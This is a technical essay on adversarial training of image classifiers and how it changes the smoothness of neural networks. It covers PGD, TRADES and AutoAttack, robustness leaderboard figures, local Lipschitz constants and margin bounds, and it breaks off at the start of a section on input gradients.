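# How adversarial training changes the smoothness of neural networks

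## Adversarial training and what is meant by a smooth network

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. The developer slightly alters each training example, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and then trains the network on the altered example with its original label. The resulting network, called a robust model, resists small malicious changes to its input far better than a standard model, which is trained on unaltered examples. Its output also changes more slowly in general as the input changes, and researchers loosely call such a network smooth. Almost all research on how much smoother robust models are, and whether smoothness explains their resistance, has used image classifiers. Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

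### From pixels to adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function whose input *x* is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, from 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels each. The classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit gap is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so a positive gap means the prediction is correct. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. At a gap of zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. When the gap is negative,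 the prediction is wrong and the loss is above log 2.

Standard training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss over the training images, but this objective does not cover the space around each image, where researchers found adversarial examples. These are inputs very close to a correctly classified one, but the network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which an unnoticeable perturbation changes the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

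Whether two images are "very close" depends on the norm used to measure the distance between them. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image whose values all lie within ε of the original's. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The two norms allow quite different attacks. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, and an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 radius is only 0.5, but the attacker may concentrate the entire change in one value. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm and radius are given.

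Such radii are small compared with the distances between classes. *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a UCSD ML post by researchers who published a 2020 paper on the subject, reports that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance. A perturbation of 0.031 moves an image less than halfway to any training image of another class, so the training data do not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

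### The min-max problem and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation δ, within the allowed ball, that makes the loss *L* on image *x* with label *y* as large as possible. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this worst loss is small. If it were small for every image and every allowed δ, no attack within the ball could succeed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack algorithm stands in for it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

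$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

In an example with ε = 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255, one pixel starts at 100/255. Backpropagation normally gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, but here it gives the derivative with respect to the pixels. The algorithm raises the pixel to 102/255 if its derivative is positive and lowers it to 98/255 if it is negative. Every other pixel also moves by 2/255, up or down according to the sign of its own derivative. The algorithm then recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. After four upward steps the pixel is at 108/255. A fifth would take it outside the ball, so the projection Π clips it back to 108/255. The projection also keeps values inside the valid pixel range. After the last step, the developer computes the loss of the final image under the original label, takes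 the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Because this update changes the network slightly, the next batch of images needs new perturbations.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as a non-robust one.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on adversarially trained networks. From these results they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

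### FGSM training and TRADES

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is older and requires less computation. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the loss were exactly linear inside the ball, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack, because each pixel would change the loss by its derivative times the distance it moved, so moving every pixel as far as the limit permits would increase the loss most. FGSM training is thus adversarial training that solves the inner problem for a linear approximation of the loss.

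How good the approximation is depends on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The standard model kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD, so the one-step attack missed a great many adversarial examples. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. One step had become almost as damaging as twenty, which already hints at a straighter loss. (Training against one-step attacks has a failure of its own, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses.)

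TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the objective. UCSD ML give it as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

Here *x'* is any point in the ball around *x*. TRADES keeps the loss on the unmodified image, but the inner search no longer uses the label and instead looks for the nearby image whose output differs most from the output at *x*. The weight β sets how much that difference counts. TRADES is close to an explicit smoothness penalty, so the low sensitivity of a TRADES model is partly by design. PGD training has no such term, so smoothness in a PGD-trained model is more informative.

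### AutoAttack and robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and a weak attack gives an overestimate. PGD's strength depends on its step size and number of steps, which researchers used to choose for themselves. PGD can also fail because of gradient masking, where the gradients are too small or misleading to guide the search even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

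AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes much of that discretion. It runs four attacks without hand-set parameters and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. As Wang and colleagues list them, two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it is useful against masking. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robustness figures in the original publications. Recent models still show a modest difference. For eleven ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0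 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally accepts only defences with non-zero input gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, because other defences often just obstruct gradient-based attacks. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a single model. One such attack lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model, from 75.28% to 73.10%.

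The table gives reference points from RobustBench and, for ImageNet, from the model list of Croce and colleagues. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both in ℓ∞. (TRADES used 0.031, a hair less than 8/255.)

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
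| CIFAR-10, best listed (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a very wide network whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. The ImageNet leaderboard is incomplete. It omits a one-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion images, for which Wang and colleagues report 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Submissions seem to have stalled, and perhaps progress has too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no RobustBench model newer than 2024.

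Bunzel also found that ℓ∞-robust models have lower clean accuracy than standard models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Most of the smoothness measurements date from 2018 to 2020, when a good CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of around 45% to 55%. It is an open question how far these results apply to models with a robust accuracy of 70% or more.

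### Slope, bending and distance

"Smooth" can refer to several different properties, and even a function of one variable can have some of them without the others. Suppose the network misclassifies once its loss passes a threshold, and the loss at the input is 1 unit below that threshold (the units are arbitrary). Suppose also that at distance *r* from the input the loss has risen by *gr* + ½ν*r*², where *g* is the slope at the input and ν is the curvature.

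If the loss starts one unit below the threshold for misclassification and rises with slope 1 and no bending, it reaches the threshold at distance 1. With slope 1 and bending 4, it reaches the threshold at distance 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrate this with curves that have the same loss and slope at the input, where more upward bending brings the misclassified point closer. With slope 0.1 and bending 7.6, the distance is still 0.5, although anyone who measured only the slope would rate this input ten times safer. The distance is also 0.5 for a straight line with slope 1 that starts half a unit below the threshold, although the function has the same shape as in the first example.

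Slope as a measure of smoothness also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes their slopes ten times as large, but it changes no predictions and leaves every input the same distance from the decision boundary.

Four quantities make these distinctions precise for real networks. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a small ball around an input. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss (or of a logit) with respect to the pixels, evaluated at that input. Curvature is how fast this gradient changes as the input moves, and it determines local linearity, which is how closely the loss follows its straight-line approximation. The input margin is the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. If the margin is larger than ε, the network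 is by definition robust at radius ε for that input and norm, while the other three quantities can at most help explain this robustness.

These kinds of smoothness are different from flatness in the weights, which goes by similar names. The loss depends on both the input and the weights, and one can study how it changes with either. Work on "flat minima" holds the data fixed and perturbs the weights, usually to explain why a network does well on new data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that their Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) is taken with respect to the inputs, not the weights.

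The loss can change in flatness with respect to the weights without changing with respect to the inputs. Consider a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, and leave out bias terms for simplicity. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function from pixels to logits unchanged, so all four input quantities stay the same, but the curvature of the loss in those weights becomes very different. The two kinds of flatness may still be related in practice. Adversarial Weight Perturbation, a 2020 method that perturbs weights as well as inputs during training, scores 56.17% on RobustBench, against 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture. Perturbing the weights therefore improved robustness, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the input quantities changed too.

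### Cause or by-product

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether the regularity they saw in robust models is the main effect of adversarial training and the cause of the robustness, or a by-product of something more complicated. Regularity could cause robustness because a small perturbation cannot change a slowly varying output enough to reverse the logit gap. UCSD ML support this explanation with a theorem: if points of different classes lie at least 2*r* apart, some function with a local Lipschitz constant of 1/*r* is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius *r*. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and training may find a different one.

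The rival account attributes both smoothness and robustness to a change in the features that a network uses. A non-robust feature is an input pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Standard training does not discourage the use of such features, but adversarial training does, because the inner maximization reverses them on every batch. Only patterns that a small perturbation cannot reverse remain useful. The output of a network built on those patterns would change little when the input changes slightly, making the network both smooth and robust.

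Observing that robust models are smooth does not decide between these accounts, and successful adversarial training guarantees some smoothness anyway. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if training brings the worst loss in a ball down to 0.1, the loss cannot vary by more than 0.1 inside it. A more promising test is to train with a penalty on slope or bending instead of adversarial examples. If smoothness causes the robustness, the penalty should make a network about as robust as adversarial training does. If the features cause it, a penalty that leaves them in place should shrink the logit gap along with the slope, and so improve robustness much less.

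## Local Lipschitz constants of robust and standard networks

Testing whether smoothness causes robustness requires a measure of smoothness. The local Lipschitz constant is the measure closest to the everyday meaning of the word. Adversarial training lowers this constant near the test images by a factor of about 4 to 110, depending on the dataset and the network. But among networks that are already fairly robust, the constant poorly predicts which is most robust. One likely reason is that it depends on the scale of the logits.

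### Global and local constants

Let *f* be the function from an image to its vector of logits. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of possible inputs:

$$L_{\text{global}} = \sup_{x_1 \ne x_2} \frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}$$

The local constant at an image *x* compares *x* only with the points in a ball of radius ε around it:

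$$L_{\varepsilon}(x) = \sup_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Lipschitz constants depend heavily on the choice of norm. Suppose a logit is a linear function of a CIFAR-10 image, with a derivative of 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values. Its constant is 30.72 in the ℓ∞ norm, because an attacker can change every value by the full allowed amount and the effects add up. In the ℓ2 norm, its constant is only about 0.55. So Lipschitz constants from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same norms for the input and the output.

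Definitions of the local constant also differ in whether one of the two points is fixed at *x*. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, fix one point there, as in the formula above. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, let both points vary within the region. Consider a function of one variable that is flat up to a distance of 0.02 from *x* and then climbs with slope 100 until it reaches 1 at a distance of 0.03. With one point fixed at *x*, the constant is 1/0.03, or about 33. With both points free, it is 100, the steepest slope in the region. The fixed version is enough for questions about robustness, since an attacker always starts from *x*.

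### Bounds from below and from above

A gradient search for the local Lipschitz constant works much like PGD, but it maximizes the ratio of output change to input change instead of the loss. The search may miss the point where this ratio is largest, so its result is a lower bound on the constant. If the gradients are misleading, as they are under gradient masking, a network can look much smoother than it is.

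An upper bound requires a proof that covers every point in the region. The crudest method multiplies the norms of the layers. The norm of a linear layer is the most it can stretch a change in its input, and a ReLU never stretches anything, so the product bounds the network's global constant. This bound can be very loose. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(10*x*). Its output is ten times the first unit minus ten times the second, which is always zero. The true constant is therefore zero, but the layers have ℓ∞ norms of 10 and 20, so the bound is 200. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove more generally that the norms of all layers in a ReLU network can be arbitrarily large while its Lipschitz constant is 0.

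Xu and Sivaranjani obtain much tighter upper bounds by using information about the region. A ReLU has slope 0 when it is off and slope 1 when it is on. A method that covers all possible inputs has to allow every unit any slope from 0 to 1. Within a small ball, many units never switch, so their slopes are known exactly. The algorithm bounds the slopes and solves a small optimization problem at each layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input) at the centre. The bounds apply to feedforward networks and use the ℓ2 norm.

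Local Lipschitz constants cannot feasibly be computed exactly for networks of practical size. The problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give an exact algorithm in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, but they also prove that even approximating the constant is hard in general. Shi and colleagues (2022) matched exact results on tiny models in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* and note that the exact methods could not handle slightly larger ones. The comparisons of robust and standard networks below therefore use gradient searches, which give lower bounds.

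### The measurements of Yang and colleagues

The most extensive comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who averaged the local constant over the test images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The ℓ1 norm in the numerator sums the absolute changes in all the outputs. For each image, the search took ten gradient steps of size ε/5. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a 40-layer wide residual network and a radius of 0.031. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes, they used a ResNet-50, images of 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 0.005. They trained each network once, so small differences between the rows below may be due to chance.

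The comparison covers standard training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES and three other methods. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the input gradient, and local linear regularization penalizes how far the loss departs from linear. The version of robust self-training (RST) used here adds λ times the adversarial loss to the loss on unmodified images. Robust accuracy is accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack.

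| Training method | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.71 | 0.00% | 32,228.51 | 7.89% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 21.32% | 886.75 | 62.14% |
| Local linear regularization | 94.68 | 22.05% | 4,795.66 | 52.62% |
| RST, λ=0.5 | 20.67 | 39.58% | 451.57 | 79.24% |
| RST, λ=1 | 23.15 | 40.89% | 355.43 | 79.69% |
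| RST, λ=2 | 23.80 | 41.75% | 394.40 | 81.41% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51% | 287.97 | 82.25% |
| TRADES, β=1 | 28.01 | 43.66% | 2,144.66 | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β=3 | 22.42 | 46.63% | 396.67 | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β=6 | 13.05 | 48.58% | 200.90 | 82.13% |

Adversarial training lowered the local Lipschitz constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. TRADES with β=6, which includes a smoothness penalty, lowered it by factors of 33 and 160. Adversarial training also lowered the constant on two datasets of digits. On SVHN (house numbers), it fell from 149.82 with standard training to 16.51. On MNIST (handwritten digits), it fell from 67.25 to 8.84 in a small network and from 23.06 to 6.09 in a larger one.

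Because these figures are lower bounds, the standard CIFAR-10 network's average local Lipschitz constant is at least 425.71, but the adversarially trained network's could be higher than 26.23. Still, the search would have to miss a great deal to account for a sixteenfold difference. Restart experiments by Mądry and colleagues also suggest that gradient searches give consistent results on adversarially trained networks.

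Yang and colleagues do not say whether *f* outputs logits or probabilities, but it almost certainly outputs logits, because their averages are implausibly large for probabilities. Two probability vectors differ by at most 2 in the ℓ1 norm. A single search step on CIFAR-10 has length 0.0062, and at that distance the ratio for probabilities can't exceed 2/0.0062, or about 323. The standard network averaged 425.71. On Restricted ImageNet, the step is 0.001 and the limit is 2,000, but the measured average was 32,228.51. Probabilities could produce such averages only if the search typically ended much less than one step from the image, and it is hard to see how it could.

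Multiplying the local Lipschitz constant by the ball's radius gives a limit on how far the logits can move within the ball. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, this limit is 425.71 × 0.031 = 13.2, summed over ten logits. It is 0.81 for the adversarially trained network and 0.40 for TRADES with β=6.

### Similar constants, different robustness

Telling a standard network from a robust one is an easy test for a measure of smoothness. The local Lipschitz constant does much worse on the harder comparisons between the other rows of the table.

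On CIFAR-10, gradient regularization and TRADES with β=1 produced nearly equal local Lipschitz constants, 28.53 and 28.01, but robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 21.32% with gradient regularization and 43.66% with TRADES. Clean accuracy explains little of this gap. The network with gradient regularization classified 80.74% of unmodified test images correctly and kept about a quarter of those under attack, while the TRADES network classified 84.96% correctly and kept about half. The gap was similar under a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with robust accuracies of 19.15% for gradient regularization and 42.22% for TRADES. Yang and colleagues write that adversarial training, RST and TRADES give much smoother networks than gradient regularization does. Most of the Restricted ImageNet results support this, but on CIFAR-10 the constants for gradient regularization and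 adversarial training differ by less than a tenth.

The order reverses on Restricted ImageNet, where TRADES with β=1 had a higher local Lipschitz constant than gradient regularization (2,144.66 against 886.75) but also higher robust accuracy (79.90% against 62.14%).

The RST results also conflict with the simple view that smoother networks are more robust. Increasing λ gives the adversarial loss more weight, making RST more like adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the more robust networks in this series were less smooth. From RST with λ=0.5 to adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 39.58% to 43.51%, and the local Lipschitz constant rose from 20.67 to 26.23. Across all seven CIFAR-10 networks that saw adversarial examples during training, the rank correlation between smoothness and robust accuracy is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. Seven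 networks are too few for a firm estimate, but these results give no reason to think that the constant could identify the most robust of them.

An experiment that Yang and colleagues ran for another purpose gives better support for the link between smoothness and robustness. Their robust networks overfitted badly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but 43.51% on test images. To reduce the overfitting, they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to adversarial training, RST (λ=2) and two settings of TRADES, on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. In all eight comparisons, each within a single training method, the network with the lower local Lipschitz constant had the higher robust accuracy. With TRADES (β=3) on SVHN, dropout lowered the constant from 10.15 to 4.99 and raised robust accuracy from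 54.37% to 62.41%. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59 and robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. But dropout also affects how well a network generalizes, which could account for the changes in both measures.

A network can also be too smooth. With the smaller MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the local Lipschitz constant from 7.83 to 2.87, but robust accuracy fell from 96.66% to 93.68% and clean accuracy from 98.96% to 97.54%. A function that never changes has a constant of zero and is useless as a classifier. UCSD ML therefore describes diminishing returns from lowering the constant and advises against making it as small as possible.

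Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found a case in which a larger local constant accompanies greater robustness. They trained wide residual networks of three widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10. They measured the local constant as the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss's input gradient over ten attack steps. Because this measure uses the loss rather than the logits, the values aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues. Wider networks generally had larger constants throughout training. Yet at the usual TRADES setting, robust accuracy was 47.81% for the narrowest network and 54.18% for one ten times as wide.

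Wu and colleagues resolve this by splitting robustness into two parts. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. They define perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct. Stability fell from 69.33% in the narrowest network to 67.25% in the widest, as the larger constants would suggest, but clean accuracy rose from 76.26% to 84.90%. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images on which the network's prediction is wrong but stable. This share was 21.5% for the narrow network and 13.1% for the wide one, which means that much of the narrow network's smoothness was on images it misclassified.

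The same split explains why increasing smoothness eventually stops improving robust accuracy. For the narrowest network, raising the weight of the TRADES penalty from 6 to 21 increased stability from 69.33% to 75.17% but lowered robust accuracy from 47.81% to 46.26%, because clean accuracy fell by more than seven points. A strong penalty helped the widest network more, and its robust accuracy peaked at 56.43% with a weight of 18.

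Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the effect of width. They prove that, in a fully connected network whose weights stay close to their starting values, the gradient norm is at most of the order of the square root of width times depth. This upper limit allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't prove that they are, so the measurements are better evidence of the effect.

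### Rescaled logits and a bound on the input margin

The local Lipschitz constant alone can't determine how robust a network is, because it grows with the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 increases the constant but changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial examples.

This problem arises in practice because training gives networks different logit scales. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, standard training can keep lowering the loss just by making the logits larger. With two classes, for example, a correctly classified image with a logit gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the gap to 20 and cuts the loss to about two billionths. In adversarial training, the loss also counts perturbed images that the network gets wrong, and these errors discourage large logits. A misclassified image with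 a gap of −1 has a loss of 1.31, and multiplying the logits by ten raises that loss to 10. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that would have restrained the logits in all their networks. Part of the sixteenfold difference on CIFAR-10 may well be due to logit scale.

A repair is to compare the constant with the logit gap. Let *m* be the gap at a correctly classified image, and suppose that no single logit changes by more than *L* per unit of distance within the ball. At a distance *d*, the correct class's logit has fallen by at most *Ld*, and a rival's has risen by at most *Ld*. The gap is then still at least *m* − 2*Ld*, which is positive as long as *d* is less than *m*/(2*L*). Hence

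$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \min\!\Big(\varepsilon,\; \frac{m}{2L}\Big)$$

The bound is capped at ε because *L* holds only inside the ball. Yang and colleagues prove the special case that when *L* is 1/*r*, a gap of 2 guarantees robustness at radius *r*. The constant they measure, written Λ here, sums the changes in all the logits, so it already counts both the fall of the correct logit and the rise of its rival. With Λ, the factor of 2 is therefore unnecessary, and the bound is the smaller of ε and *m*/Λ.

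Suppose an image has a gap of 1.5 in a network with Λ = 26.23. Then *m*/Λ is 0.057, which is more than 0.031, so no attack within the ball can succeed. If Λ is 425.71, even a gap of 6 guarantees a margin of only 0.014, or 3.6/255. For a guarantee over the full radius of 0.031, the gap must exceed 13.2 in this second network but only 0.81 in the first. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both *m* and Λ by ten and leaves the bound as it was. (These values of Λ are the averages for the two CIFAR-10 networks and come from lower bounds. A real guarantee needs an upper bound for the particular image.)

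The ratio also shows why a large logit gap alone doesn't make a network robust. UCSD ML point out that standard training drives the function to large values at the training points, but in a neural network this does not put the decision boundary far away. Even a large gap can shrink to zero within a very short distance of a training point.

Even *m*/Λ can understate a network's robustness. Adding the same quantity to all ten logits changes neither the probabilities nor the predictions, but it raises Λ if that quantity varies steeply with the input. Cross-entropy does not penalize this. A better version uses the slope of the difference between the correct logit and each rival, because anything common to all the logits cancels out. For each rival, the guaranteed distance is the difference at *x* divided by the largest rate at which that difference changes.

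The bound could explain the mismatched pairs if the networks have different logit gaps. On CIFAR-10, the network with gradient regularization needs a gap above 0.88 for a guarantee over the full ball, and the one with TRADES (β=1) needs 0.87. If many more test images clear this threshold in the TRADES network, that would explain its higher robust accuracy. Training accuracy provides some evidence for this. Gradient regularization reached only 94.90% on its own training images, against 99.76% for TRADES, so it seems to have fitted the classes less decisively. But Yang and colleagues do not report logit gaps, so the explanation remains a guess. In the Restricted ImageNet pair, the TRADES network's constant is 2.4 times as large, so its gaps would have to be more than 2.4 times as large for the bound to give it a stronger guarantee.

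Averaging is another possible cause, since a few outliers can dominate an average. UCSD ML chose an average because they wanted a function that is smooth on the whole, even with a few outliers. If 5% of the images had a constant of 40,000 and the other 95% had one of 150, the average would be about 2,140, close to the figure for TRADES on Restricted ImageNet, even though the function would be very smooth around almost all the images. A median, or better still the distribution of *m*/Λ over the images, would settle whether averaging is the cause.

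The bound guarantees robustness when the ratio of gap to constant is high, but a low ratio doesn't prove that an attack exists. The search for Λ maximizes the change in the logits, and that change may favor the correct class. Two networks with the same gap and constant can therefore differ in robustness.

### Smoothness near the images and elsewhere

The measurements so far cover only small balls around test images. Robustness at those images does not constrain the network outside the balls, so a robust network can still have a large global Lipschitz constant. Suppose one class sits at 0 on a line and the other at 1. One function stays at −1 up to 0.45, climbs with slope 20 to reach 1 at 0.55, and stays there. Another climbs steadily from −1 to 1 with slope 2. Both change sign at 0.5, so each class has a margin of 0.5 under either function, although the first function's global constant is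 ten times as large. The first function is flat near both classes, and its middle section could be arbitrarily steep without moving the boundary.

Liang and Huang prove that if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can be perfectly accurate and robust at radius ε and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant.

Liang and Huang also tested the common practice of keeping layer norms small in the hope of gaining robustness. The reasoning is that large layer norms make the global constant large, which makes the local constants large, which makes predictions fragile. The two proofs show that each of the first two steps can fail. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with four penalties or limits on the weights: weight decay, a cap on the singular values of each layer (the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions),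 and direct penalties on the layers' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. All the networks had almost no robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 and 4/255, so they compared them at 1/255.

Even there, the strongest setting of each method gave lower robust accuracy than training without any such limit, in all sixteen combinations of network and method. For the ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.0% without a limit and 20.0% with the strongest ℓ∞ penalty. Some milder settings helped a little. A moderate cap on singular values raised the same network's robust accuracy to 43.2%, but that is hard to call a defence at one-eighth of the usual radius. Liang and Huang suggest that small weights restrict a network's ability to become flat around the images, since a function that is flat near the data has to change quickly in between.

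Liang and Huang trained the four architectures with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which pulls the logits of an image and its adversarial version together. The layers' ℓ∞ norms were similar to those of standard networks or larger, and they were especially large in the robust ResNet and SENet. A general shrinking of the weights therefore doesn't explain the lower local constants of robust networks.

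These norms are only weak evidence about the global constant, however. The product bound is loose, and many convolutional networks, including the usual ResNets, contain batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. Multiplying the preceding layer's weights by ten therefore makes that layer's norm ten times as large but leaves the network's output practically unchanged. So Liang and Huang have shown that robust networks don't need small layer norms, but they have not measured whether adversarial training raises or lowers the global constant.

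### Newer models and models of other kinds

Most of this evidence is from 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the CIFAR-10 models that now reach a robust accuracy above 70%. Recent work has concentrated on better bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their certified local bounds align closely with robustness, but they trained their robust network with a Jacobian penalty rather than adversarial training.

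No published work appears to compare the local Lipschitz constants of adversarially trained and standard vision-language models or language models. Measuring them would be straightforward for a vision-language model's image inputs, which are still pixels. A model such as CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding, a vector that represents its content, with the embedding of one caption per class, then multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor. A comparison of Lipschitz constants would have to correct for that factor for the same reason that it has to correct for the scale of logits.

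Language models present a harder problem because their input is a sequence of discrete tokens, with no small step from one to the next. A researcher would have to perturb the token embeddings instead and measure distance between embeddings. Unlike pixel values, which have a fixed range, embeddings have no natural unit. If a developer multiplied all the embeddings by ten and divided the weights that act on them by ten, the model would give the same response to every text, but its Lipschitz constant with respect to the embeddings would be ten times smaller. The gap-over-Lipschitz bound corrects only for the scale of the output, so it does not remove this ambiguity. Distances would have to be expressed relative to something in the model itself, such as the typical distance between two token embeddings. Even then, a small ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token, in which case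 smoothness inside the ball is not direct evidence of robustness to attacks that change the text.

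## Size of the input gradient

The input gradient is practical to measure on large ImageNet networks because it takes only one backward pass per image, while estimating a local Lipschitz constant requires searching a ball around each image. On those networks, loss gradients are roughly 50 to 100 times smaller in robust models than in standard models. A first-order calculation gives a reason to expect smaller gradients in robust models. But the size of the loss gradient also depends on how confident the network is, and a network can have a tiny gradient at an image without being robust there.

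### The worst perturbation to first order

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about *g*·δ, which is each pixel's derivative times its change, summed over the pixels. Suppose an image has three pixels, with *g* = (2, −3, 6), and the attacker's limit is 0.01.

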